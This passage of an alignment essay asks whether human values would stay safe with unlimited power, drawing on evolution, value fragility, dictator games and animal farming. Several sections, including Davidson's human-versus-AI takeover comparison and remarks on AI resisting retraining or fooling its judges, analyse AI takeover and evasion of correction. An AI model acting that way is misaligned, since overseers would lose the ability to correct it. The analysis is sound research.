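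The story of Ev is a better objection than the original comparison with evolution, because it doesn't depend on the peculiar way that genes influence brains. But it is also weaker, because some of Ev's surprises, such as tattoos and pet puppies, are harmless, and her absence lasted about 5,000 generations. The story is a reason to expect surprises from an AI that runs unsupervised for a long time, but it doesn't show that most of them would be disastrous.

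### Whether evolution succeeded after all

Some writers reject the idea that humans are a failure by evolution's standards. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) argues that it is technically incorrect to say that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food, and people still have them. On this view, the human case suggests that trained traits are fairly robust.

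Soares grants that evolution can't want anything, but he thinks this makes matters worse. A powerful AI might likewise decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count as clear goals, and it might not care about them even if they were clear. The comparison is not exact, because developers do have intentions and can act on them when they see a model going wrong.

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures evolution's success by how many copies of a species' genes exist. By that measure, he calculates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. With about eight billion people alive, that would put a typical great ape species at fewer than 800,000 members. Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that people use contraception or that few of them consciously pursue fitness, because only the total counts. In his view,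 failure would be a species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing, and nobody has found ruins left by such a species. But nobody has found another species that reached this stage and flourished either, so the record contains a single case.

Readers of the essay objected that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to others*, not genes that reach large totals, and that it does so even if the whole population suffers. Suppose carriers of some gene always leave 10 per cent more offspring than everyone else, but the population shrinks by 12 per cent a generation once everyone carries it. If each child inherits the gene from one parent, it will spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 96 generations. Fifty generations after everyone has it, a population of a million will have fallen to about 1,700. This is a disaster by Cannell's standard,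 even though the gene succeeded by the standard that selection applies.

Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and whole species, and that humans do well by any reasonable measure. His critics said he was looking at an extreme result and deciding afterwards that it had been the goal, a problem that also affects attempts to say what somebody's "true values" are. Most countries now have birth rates well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep their populations stable, though one reader put the world average at 2.3.

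Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) defines success even more broadly. She suggests that natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever is good at existing, including ideas, tools and rocks. Humanity might spread across galaxies, which would be an extraordinary success by that standard, but she also sees a large chance that it will destroy itself. She finds it surprising that crude urges from 200,000 years ago have worked out so well.

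One reader did not find humanity's success surprising, because survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal. People have to stay alive to pursue art, comfort or grandchildren, so they will tend to promote the survival of their species whether or not evolution gave them that goal. This seems to be the decisive objection to using human success as reassurance about AI. Whatever an AI wanted, it would also have reasons to survive and spread, but its developers want it to be kind or honest, which is not useful for every goal. One of Cannell's defenders noted that the world's cattle have an even greater total body mass than humans, and only because people breed them for food.

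Another defence of Cannell is that selection corrects its errors. Groups that have few children shrink, and over many generations people who want children for their own sake may replace them. Developers can do something similar by retraining or replacing a model that turns out to have the wrong values. But a critic of this defence pointed out that people who prefer small families might develop technologies such as life extension faster than selection could act against that preference. Retraining has the same limit, since it works only while developers can change the AI faster than it can prevent the changes.

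## Whether a human with unlimited power would be safe

Pope's dog-lover might keep dogs alive at any level of power, but premise 4 requires a person's values to stay safe for everyone the new power could harm. People often disagree about this premise because they mean different things by "safe".

### Three meanings of "safe"

Suppose one person gains complete and permanent control of the world, along with a superintelligent AI that does whatever they ask. The minimum standard for calling this ruler safe is that they don't kill or enslave anybody. A more demanding standard is that everyone else gets a good life, with enough wealth and freedom to live more or less as they choose. The most demanding standard is that the ruler brings about a future close to the best one possible.

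A ruler could give everyone a good life and still fall far short of the best possible future. For example, the ruler might make everyone on Earth healthy and rich but leave the rest of the galaxy empty. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so anyone who thinks value grows with the number of happy lives would say the ruler had wasted nearly all of it.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that near-best futures are a small target on most plausible moral views. One reason is that the value of a future may be the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten. A future that scores 90 per cent on each has only about 35 per cent of the best possible value (0.9^10). One that scores perfectly on nine and 5 per cent on the tenth has only 5 per cent, even though its average score is above 90 per cent.

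Optimists about human rulers often point out that such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing, so anyone with slightly more goodwill than ill will would improve everybody's life. This argument supports expecting good lives, but it doesn't show that the ruler would get close to the best possible future. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader argued that future people will be so different from us that we should expect their future to be neutral. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out bad futures to concentrate on making good ones better.

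### Whether value fragility applies to people

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why value fragility would be a problem for AIs but not for humans. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that these similarities would stop their values from diverging under extreme optimization. If their values did diverge, one person's perfect future might be worth no more to another than a random arrangement of matter.

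Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians might also disagree about exactly which experience is most pleasant, and each faction could regard the others' perfect futures as worthless.

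Two people can have values of the same form and still be a danger to each other. Carlsmith's egoists, Bob and Sally, want the same things, but each wants them for themselves. Few people are that selfish, but most care more about their own family and community than about strangers, which can cause a milder form of the same conflict.

Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks moral systems agree in everyday life because people built them all to fit the same cases. Nearly all of them approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, Alexander suggests, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality might have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones. He compares moral systems to San Francisco trains that share a stretch of track and then go to opposite ends of the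 region. If he is right, most people's decency in ordinary life doesn't show where their values would lead when taken to extremes.

If any small difference in values is ruinous, you can't trust anyone else with power, or even your future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this absurd conclusion, and he doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximizer (an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible), both at not killing everyone and at making the future a nice place to live. He gives little argument for this judgement and puts more weight on the thought that the underlying problem is the balance of power.

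### Which differences are ruinous

Yudkowsky's original examples of value fragility each leave out one thing people care about. Without boredom, the future might be a single excellent experience repeated forever. Without a concern for reality, people might spend their lives in machines that simulate a good life. Without consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy any of it. Carlsmith reports that Grace has pointed out that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) responds to a case for catastrophe that includes value fragility.

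A toy case shows why the kind of difference matters. Suppose a ruler spends a share *h* of a fixed stock of resources on happiness and the rest, *v*, on variety. One subject thinks a good future needs both equally and values it at √(*hv*). The ruler values it at *h*^*w* × *v*^(1−*w*), where *w* is the weight the ruler puts on happiness. The ruler's best choice is to spend the share *w* on happiness, which gives the subject 2√(*w*(1 − *w*)) of the highest value attainable.

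| Ruler's weight on happiness | Share spent on variety | Value to the subject, compared with the best future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 20% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

The ruler optimizes as hard as possible in every row, and the percentages stay the same however many resources there are. A ruler who weighs the two goods a little differently does almost no harm, while one who doesn't care about variety at all ruins the future for the subject. Many human disagreements are about how much weight to give things both sides care about, so they may be less dangerous than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. But the toy case assumes that ruler and subject mean the same thing by "happiness" and "variety", so two utilitarians with different ideas of perfect pleasure might belong in the last row.

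In a later essay, Carlsmith separates value fragility from the claim that people's values would not converge after reflection. Reflection might lead everyone to the same values even if any other values would be ruinous, or it might leave people with different values that they could all live with. The danger is greatest if people's values still differ after reflection and those differences are ruinous. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often end up with the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various humans would choose after reflection were pretty great.

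He also describes values that are not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be happy in a universe run by a paperclip maximizer. People whose main concern is to prevent suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer. Some desires are also satiable, meaning that a modest amount of resources satisfies them almost completely. A ruler who can get 99 per cent of what they want from a single solar system has little reason to take everything from everyone else.

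Niceness, in Carlsmith's sense, also helps. A nice ruler gives some weight to how things go *by other people's values*, so their optimization benefits other people too. The weight can be small, since one-millionth of the Milky Way would be at least 100,000 stars, plenty to give everyone now alive a good life. Carlsmith notes several ways this could fail. The ruler's other priorities might always come first, just as someone who wishes every ant well may never do anything for ants. The ruler also has to know how to help people on their own terms, without slipping in the ruler's own preferences. And a tiny share would disappoint anyone whose values call for as much as possible.

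### Values outside familiar conditions

The discussion so far has assumed that people have definite values that would guide their use of unlimited power. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI safety for many years, doubts this. In a comment quoted in *Human safety problem*, he compares a human being to "a really badly designed AI" that has passed certain tests, but only on a very narrow range of inputs. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different.

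Dai thinks that even an AI that sincerely wanted to help could cause such failures. It might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them something far more addictive than today's video games. It might also produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that searches for whatever a person would like most is, in effect, searching for whatever best exploits the flaws in that person's judgement. Turner makes a good case that an agent won't look for ways to fool itself, but a ruler's helpful AI might still find ways to fool the ruler, even if neither of them intends it.

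In one of Dai's examples, a person playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has evolved creatures that seem sentient. Most people have no reliable instinct about whether it is all right to turn the game off, whether it matters if the player saves it first but never intends to resume it, or whether it matters if an identical copy is running on the same machine. Always leaving the game running isn't safe either, because it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere. A ruler with unlimited power might face questions like these all the time, at a much larger scale.

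One reader thought instinct would keep people safe, since someone whose theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people may hold back because it feels wrong. Dai answered that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience, though he later agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other. He doubted that these checks would hold up against a much more powerful influence, since ideologies like Nazism have already overcome them in many people.

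Another reader pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in surroundings very different from those in which humans evolved, which counts against the idea that human judgement fails as soon as conditions change. But people adapted to those surroundings over many generations, and they argued with one another along the way. A single ruler might have to adapt to stranger conditions within a few years, with nobody able to overrule them.

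### Whether reflection would bring people together

A ruler who started with poor values might improve them by thinking. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine this hope in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a near-best future, because the dictator would work out what was truly valuable and then want to bring it about.

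Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a human with unlimited power would be safe. People today agree that things like health and wealth are important, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so two people who disagree about what makes life good can both want to cure diseases. Once they have cured them all, one may want a life of pure bliss and the other a life of satisfied preferences, and those could look very different. People also face practical pressure to go along with the moral views around them, which an all-powerful ruler would not face. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

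People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. If it were entirely random, the typical distance between two people would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 times as much reflection would put them about 100 times as far apart. But if good arguments pull everyone in the same direction, people could end up closer together than they started. The random walk illustrates what would happen without such a pull and isn't evidence that there is none.

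An honest superintelligent adviser could correct a ruler's factual mistakes, but the ruler would have to want moral advice too. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. A ruler might also reject conclusions they would accept after a million years of thought, much as a Sumerian priest would struggle to see the importance of online privacy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people want more of the particular things they like and have no strong wish to do whatever turns out to be best.

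Being able to afford generosity isn't enough to make people generous. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This is only weak evidence about a ruler who could not run out of money, and such a ruler might be more generous because one person can enjoy only so much. But some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as a desire to own more and more galaxies as collector's items.

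Some writers are more hopeful and expect that a ruler with nothing to fear, unlimited time and an honest AI to consult would gradually become a better person. Critics reply that comfort tends to make people complacent, and that moral progress often comes from difficulties nobody would choose. They compare the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for. A commenter on *Alignment to Evil* adds that the ruler might not stay psychologically human for long, and that their concern for others could shrink as easily as grow.

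Reflection may also work badly for someone who has no equals. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that a person who seized power alone might be surrounded by yes-men who depended on them completely. It estimates that most of the benefit of having equals who disagree comes from going from one powerful person to somewhere between 10 and 100. Sharing power would also allow compromise, whereas a lone ruler has nobody to bargain with. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group turning the Milky Way into an ordinary kind of utopia while utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, which would leave both groups close to their ideal.

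MacAskill's estimates show how demanding the standard of a near-best future is. He once thought the future would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value if humanity survived. After considering these arguments about convergence and compromise, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. That is an average over all the ways the future might go, many of which would have more than one person in charge.

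### A human or an AI in charge

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, another researcher there, questioned the common view that an AI ruler would be a disaster and a human ruler would be safer. He found the AI models of the time kinder, more honest and more patient than most people. He thought this was because developers reward AIs for being nice, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it.

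But an AI that takes over the world is unlikely to be a typical AI, just as a person who does so is unlikely to be a typical person. Davidson explains that even if AIs are better than people on average, the AIs that seize power could be worse than the people who do, because he is much less certain about AIs' values than about people's. Suppose that human goodness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI goodness has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If only those below −1 would seize power, about 16 per cent of each group would do so. The humans among them would average −1.53 and the AIs −2.05.

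Davidson thinks this picture is too simple, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for laws and other people's freedom than on how good their long-term goals are. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good goals.

A human takeover would select for narcissism, ruthlessness and a lack of empathy. Davidson also worries about revenge and sadism, which he thinks are less likely in an AI. He accepts, though, that a secure ruler would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat people. He expects that an AI clever enough to take over would avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human might make, but a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too.

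Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He acknowledges a weak point in his case, which is that developers may train future AIs mostly on automated tasks, with rewards for getting work done. Such an AI might end up with drives like an aversion to falling behind schedule, which would be a poor basis for running the universe. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had often discussed the same question, and that several people who considered it had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better in expectation.

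The comparison is less useful for judging premise 4, which is about someone *gaining* power by any means. A person who seizes the world has shown a willingness to do so, but an AI that developers deliberately put in charge has not. The worst human rulers are therefore good evidence about people who fight their way to power, but weaker evidence about what would happen if an ordinary person were given the same power.

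### The average person, the best person or the process

The claim that learned values are *likely* to be safe depends on how the average person would use unlimited power. The average person might well leave everyone else a good life, since that would take so little goodwill. But even one of the optimists puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent for the people most likely to end up in control. Even if that estimate is optimistic about human nature, the risk is frightening because nobody could reverse the decision.

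One person who would be safe with unlimited power is enough to show that safe learned values are *possible*. Some people are so gentle and content that it is hard to picture them harming anyone, however powerful they became. They are probably the argument's best evidence under the weaker standards of safety. Dai's objection still applies to them, because they too have shown their kindness only in familiar conditions. They could also easily miss the best possible future by being wrong about something like the moral status of digital minds.

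Turner's case for studying humans depends only on the process that makes some people good. Developers who understood that process would not have to copy any actual person, weaknesses included. They could try to strengthen whatever makes people satiable and nice, the two traits that do most to weaken value fragility. Carlsmith similarly asks whether developers could make an AI's values satiable, if that is what makes human values safe. They would have to make all of its desires satiable, because an agent with even one unlimited desire could eventually use up everything its other desires leave.

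## Whether human restraint comes from values or from weakness

Even the gentlest people live among others who could stop them from doing harm. Someone who never steals may be honest, or may have few chances to steal, neighbours who would call the police and a job that pays better than theft. On the second explanation, people hold back because they have few options, their victims can retaliate and they usually gain more by cooperating. If this explains most human decency, it seriously weakens premise 4, because unlimited power would remove all of these reasons.

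Most people are probably restrained by both values and weakness to some degree. Premise 4 depends on how much of a person's restraint would remain if they had nothing to fear from others and nothing to gain by cooperating.

### Roughly equal power

A commenter on Turner and Pope's 2022 essay, tailcalled, raised the second explanation, arguing that people treat one another well partly because they have roughly equal power. Turner dismissed this objection as reasoning by analogy. Pope replied with the comparison to bird flight and argued that only about 10 bits of selection separate a median person from the kindest in a thousand.

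Ten bits of selection is very little, but the next ten add less. If kindness is normally distributed, the kindest of a thousand people will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from a million people instead adds only another 1.62. Getting twice as far above the mean as the kindest of a thousand would require choosing from about 12 billion people, more than are alive.

Pope suggests that developers who understood what makes people kind could strengthen it directly, which would be more powerful than choosing among existing people. Cattle breeders have similarly raised milk yields far beyond those of the original herds by selecting mildly in every generation. But breeders can measure the milk directly, while developers could measure kindness only at ordinary levels of power and would have to hope that any improvement carried over to greater power.

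Carlsmith also thinks that peace among humans depends partly on a balance of power. People have never shared a single set of values, and they have mostly not had to find out what their neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators. In his view, shared norms help keep the peace, but so do checks and balances, other incentives and hard limits on what anyone can do. He therefore sees AI alignment as partly a problem about power, since it would be frightening for any agent to become dictator of the future.

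One reader objected that if sharing the world with powerful agents whose values differ from theirs were bad for people, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. But a newborn human will grow up to be about as strong as everyone else, and will have work to offer and reasons to trade. Carlsmith is concerned about agents so much stronger than humans that humans have nothing to offer them. He imagines a world of AIs in which some want staples and others want thumbtacks. These AIs might make deals with one another and live in comparative harmony, but the deals need not include people.

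### Why ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how well an observation distinguishes between two explanations. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The invented figures below illustrate the difficulty.

| Observation | Probability if restraint comes from values | Probability if it comes from weakness | Likelihood ratio |
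|---|---|---|---|
| Someone behaves well when others could punish them | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Someone behaves well when nobody could | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

Someone who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely would give the first explanation a probability of 51 per cent after one observation of the first kind, and 75 per cent after one of the second kind.

About 27 independent cases of good behaviour under threat of punishment would provide as much evidence as one case without it. But this assumes that the probability of good behaviour under threat is 0.99 if people have good values and 0.95 if they are only weak, and nobody knows such probabilities to within a few points. If both probabilities are 0.99, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and no number of these cases is evidence either way. The informative cases are those in which somebody could gain by harming or neglecting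 another person and would never be punished for it.

### Parents and small children

A parent alone with a baby has about as much power over another person as anyone has in ordinary life. The baby can't fight back, leave or tell anyone. Yet most parents give up sleep, money and years of free time for their children. Weakness explains this poorly, so parents' care is good evidence that values can restrain the stronger party even when the difference in power is enormous.

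Parents are a special case, though, because natural selection strongly favoured love for one's own children. Adoptive parents show that this kind of love doesn't require a genetic tie, but adoption agencies usually screen applicants. Few people feel a similar love for a stranger's child, and an AI would have no such attachment to humanity unless its training produced one.

Parents don't always use their power well, either. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about six in ten children under five regularly experience physical punishment or psychological aggression at home. Many of these parents surely love their children, and some believe that hitting them is for their own good. A much more powerful agent could also care sincerely about people and still be badly wrong about how to treat them.

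### Rulers who gave up power

A few rulers have given up power that they could probably have kept. George Washington resigned his command of the American army in 1783 and later declined to seek a third term as president. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, handed day-to-day government to ministers in 1998 and abdicated in 2006, two years before the country's first general election. Weakness does not easily explain these decisions, although Washington cared a great deal about his reputation, and giving up power greatly improved it.

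These cases are famous partly because they are rare, and being willing to give up power is not the same as using it kindly. The Roman general Sulla had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of his opponents killed before he retired as dictator. In Bhutan, the same king's government forced out many of the about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people who left the country in the early 1990s.

The case of Leopold II of Belgium is closer to a controlled comparison because he ruled two countries at once. He was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where parliament could refuse him, but from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where he had no parliament to answer to. His agents there took hostages, and killed and mutilated people, to make villagers collect rubber, and the population may have fallen by millions through violence, hunger and disease. A Belgian who knew Leopold only as a constitutional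 king would have had little reason to expect this. He may have cared more about Belgians than about Africans, but then his conduct in Belgium would still have been a poor guide to how he would treat everyone else.

Some writers think that the cruelty of rulers is weaker evidence about human values than it appears. A commenter on *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents* points out that "power" can mean being able to do whatever one wants, or being good enough at balancing other people's interests to stay nominally on top. Most rulers have depended heavily on the second kind. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* similarly argues that a leader who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals to survive, whatever the leader's own values. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if they knew more and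 had thought for longer.) Constraints on a ruler can therefore cause harm as well as prevent it.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* goes further and describes secure, near-absolute power as a very safe context. It argues that most people are basically good in good circumstances, which no past ruler has had, because their power was always limited, contested and cut short by old age. This argument may well hold for rulers who were cruel mainly out of fear, but it fits Leopold badly, because the villagers of the Congo were no threat to his throne and he wanted their rubber for the money. Also, if past rulers' power was too insecure for their cruelty to be evidence against the optimistic view, other rulers' good behavior can't be evidence for it. The essay accepts that any prediction about how people would behave with such secure power has to come from psychology.

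### Anonymous gifts in the laboratory

The dictator game is designed to remove the threat of retaliation. An experimenter gives one participant some money and asks how much, if any, they would like to pass to a stranger, who has no say. Usually neither learns who the other is. We would expect someone who is decent only out of weakness to keep all the money.

In a dictator game, one participant decides how to split money with a recipient who has no say, and most people give some away. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which combined results from more than a hundred papers, found that dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average, and that about 36 per cent of them gave nothing. Some of this giving may be meant to impress the experimenter, since it fell by about half when Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged their experiments so that even the experimenters couldn't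 know who had given what. But when Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators know who the recipient was and learn a little about them, the average gift rose to 52 per cent, even though the recipient still couldn't identify the dictator. The dictators had no more to fear than before, so it seems they gave more because they knew something about the person receiving the money.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) poses a more serious challenge. In its experiment, everyone started with $5, and dictators received another $5 that they could share. The economist List varied what else the dictators could do.

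| What the dictator could do | Share who gave | Average transfer to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both had worked for their money | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take a dollar did not change anyone's options for giving. People who gave because they wanted the stranger to have more money should therefore have kept giving, but the proportion of givers halved. In this small-scale experiment in empowerment, a few extra options were enough to change what people did with the options they already had. The size of the temptation also mattered. In groups of about the same size, nearly twice as many people took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit.

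List suggests that the standard game practically demands a gift. An authority figure has just handed over free money and asked whether the person would like to share it, so keeping all of it looks entirely selfish. Once taking is possible, a person who gives nothing can feel fairly decent. This explanation is speculative, but the drop in giving seems solid. Zhang and Ortmann, in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated Engel's meta-analysis and confirmed most of it. Their main correction was that an option to take substantially reduces giving, whereas Engel had found no significant effect.

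Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, found a similar pattern among Czech students. The share who gave fell from 64 per cent to 42 per cent when dictators could also take up to €3, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The share who chose the most selfish option available hardly changed, going from 36 per cent to 32 per cent. Apparently, about a third of these students wanted as much as they could get in either game, and the option to take mostly affected the others.

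The experimenters also asked dictators what they thought the recipients expected of them. The average answer was a gift of about €1 when dictators could only give, and a loss of about €0.70 when they could also take. This supports List's reading, because the dictators' generosity fell along with what they believed other people expected. In another pair of treatments, recipients could choose whether to enter the game, and the option to take reduced the share of givers only from 50 to 43 per cent. Abraham and Krčál suggest that giving is more stable when the situation resembles a real request for help, but their sample was too small to establish that this fall was smaller than the one in the other pair of treatments.

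The last version of List's experiment gives the best evidence of restraint. Dictators and recipients had all spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, so the money was no longer a windfall. The dictators could have taken $5 from a stranger who would never know their name, but two-thirds neither gave nor took anything, and only 28 per cent took money. Respect for what somebody else has earned explains this restraint much better than weakness does.

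These are small sums, but people can also be generous with large ones. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, 200 adults in seven countries each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors, with almost no conditions. On average, they spent about $6,400 on things that helped other people, including roughly $1,700 given to charity. Participants asked to post about their spending on Twitter were about as generous as those asked to keep it private. However, all of them knew that researchers were studying their spending, and receiving a gift from strangers may have made them more generous than usual.

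### The wish for approval

If people's generosity depends on what they think others expect, they may mainly want approval and to fit in. This explanation falls between values and weakness. A wish for approval is a value, and it can restrain someone who has no fear of punishment, but it depends on other people being there to judge.

Matthew Barnett, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued in a discussion with Byrnes that antisocial behaviour is rare mainly because it usually fails, and that people copy it when it works. His example is cheating on schoolwork, which spread rapidly once ChatGPT made it easy. Byrnes answered that most people never weigh whether antisocial behaviour would work. Murder and theft don't occur to him in the first place, so he never has to reject them as too risky. He also thinks that anyone who studied antisocial methods as seriously as a profession would find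 some that work. He mentions a former boss who became head of research at a major American university, and whom he considers a high-functioning sociopath.

Byrnes seems right that most people don't go looking for profitable crimes. But the students who cheated with ChatGPT probably hadn't been looking for a way to cheat either. They started cheating when it became easy and their classmates were doing it, as one would expect if their honesty had depended on what their peers considered normal.

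Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, traces this behaviour to approval reward, one of the innate social rewards he proposes. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, but it also works when one person only imagines the other. Somebody saving for a car they will buy in three months feels proud of the plan today because friends would admire it. People can therefore take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching, which would explain why so many of List's dictators left a stranger's earnings alone.

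He thinks human institutions depend on this. By his rough estimate, 99 per cent of people are intrinsically motivated to follow social norms and to enforce them, which gives honest police officers and judges a realistic chance of catching the corrupt ones. A good constitution isn't enough on its own, as attempts to impose one on deeply corrupt societies have shown. If he is right, the balance of power that restrains people depends partly on values, because police officers and judges have to be willing to do their jobs. This makes human values look better than the weakness explanation suggests, but it is a fact about large groups of people who keep one another honest, and it doesn't show that any one of them would stay honest if they held power alone.

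Whether wanting approval restrains a person also depends on whose approval they want. A reader of Byrnes's essay described deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character they chose. The reader said they had been selfless to a fault before the change and afterwards began to feel proud of doing things for selfish benefit. They also reported that the deaths of loved ones had barely affected them since. This is one person's self-report, but it shows how someone might still want approval and no longer be restrained by it.

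A powerful person wouldn't need to do this on purpose, since flatterers would supply the approval. Psychologists have found that power often makes people act more freely on the goals they already have, good or bad. Byrnes adds that approval does little to preserve a person's present values. People are generally happy for their values to change if the people they admire would be impressed, so a kind ruler whose new friends admired toughness might gradually become tough and feel proud of it. Some imagined judges are harder to replace. A ruler who still wants to deserve the good opinion of a dead parent, or of God, has a judge whom no one can bribe or dismiss, though the ruler has to imagine the verdict.

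For similar reasons, Byrnes strongly doubts that approval reward would keep a very capable AI safe, although he has no proof that it wouldn't. One reader worried that such an AI might alter its own internal judge or find clever ways to fool its human judges. A wish for approval also gives the least protection to those whose disapproval nobody notices, such as animals.

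## How humans use their power over animals and ecosystems

Humanity's treatment of animals is the closest we have to a real test of whether human values stay safe as power grows. No person has ever had unlimited power over everyone else, but humanity has something close to it over other species. A pig can't retaliate, bargain with its owner or appeal to anyone who could help.

The commenter who traced human decency to roughly equal power used animals as an example and suggested that morality works partly as insurance. Healthy people support rules that protect the sick because they may fall ill themselves. Such rules can grow into a general belief in equal worth, which also benefits people who were never strong, but it is hard to predict how far the belief will spread. People do not expect to become chickens, so their treatment of chickens shows how far their concern extends without this self-interest.

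The test is imperfect because billions of people who compete with one another hold power over animals, while premise 4 is about a single agent. But this power is real, and people have used it for tens of thousands of years.

### Slaughter and fishing

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That is nearly 11 animals for every person alive. The total rose by 1.85 per cent that year, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Most of the animals were chickens, and the 4.2 billion ducks outnumbered the pigs, sheep and cows combined. It takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow, so switching from beef to chicken to help the climate may cause many more animals to die.

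The true number of deaths is higher. Some countries don't report every species, and Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes that the figures leave out animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter.

The FAO records fish catches only by weight. In *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, Mood and Brooke (2024) divided the recorded tonnage of each species by its typical weight when caught. They estimate that the average annual catch from 2000 to 2019, 77 million tonnes, contained between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion fish, which implies an average weight of 35 to 70 grams. More than a quarter of the fish were anchoveta, a small species that factories mostly process into fishmeal and oil. The estimate excludes fish that are caught illegally, thrown back or killed by lost nets.

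Mood, Lara and colleagues (*Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, 2023) used the same method for fish farms and found that the number of fish killed each year had increased ninefold since 1990. Our World in Data mentions a rival estimate of 77 billion a year, just below their range.

| Animals | Period | Number killed per year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 2024 | 87.9 billion | Figures collected by the FAO |
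| Farmed fish | 2019 | 78 to 171 billion | Tonnage divided by estimated weight |
| Wild fish | Average for 2000–2019 | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | Tonnage divided by estimated weight |

Most farmed fish suffocate in air or die in ice slurry without being stunned. Mood and colleagues found that at least 70 per cent of farmed fish have no legal welfare protection at slaughter.

Intensive farms hold most farmed animals. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, Anthis and Anthis (2019) estimate that these farms hold 74 per cent of the farmed land animals alive at any time, about 23 billion, and nearly all farmed fish. They warn that the figure for land animals relies heavily on a source with unclear methods, and that there is no standard definition of a factory farm. *Factory Farming* (2025), by the campaign group World Animal Protection, gives a figure of 76 billion factory-farmed animals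 for 2020. This figure is higher partly because it covers a whole year, and a chicken raised for meat may live for only about six weeks, so one place in a shed can hold several birds in that time.

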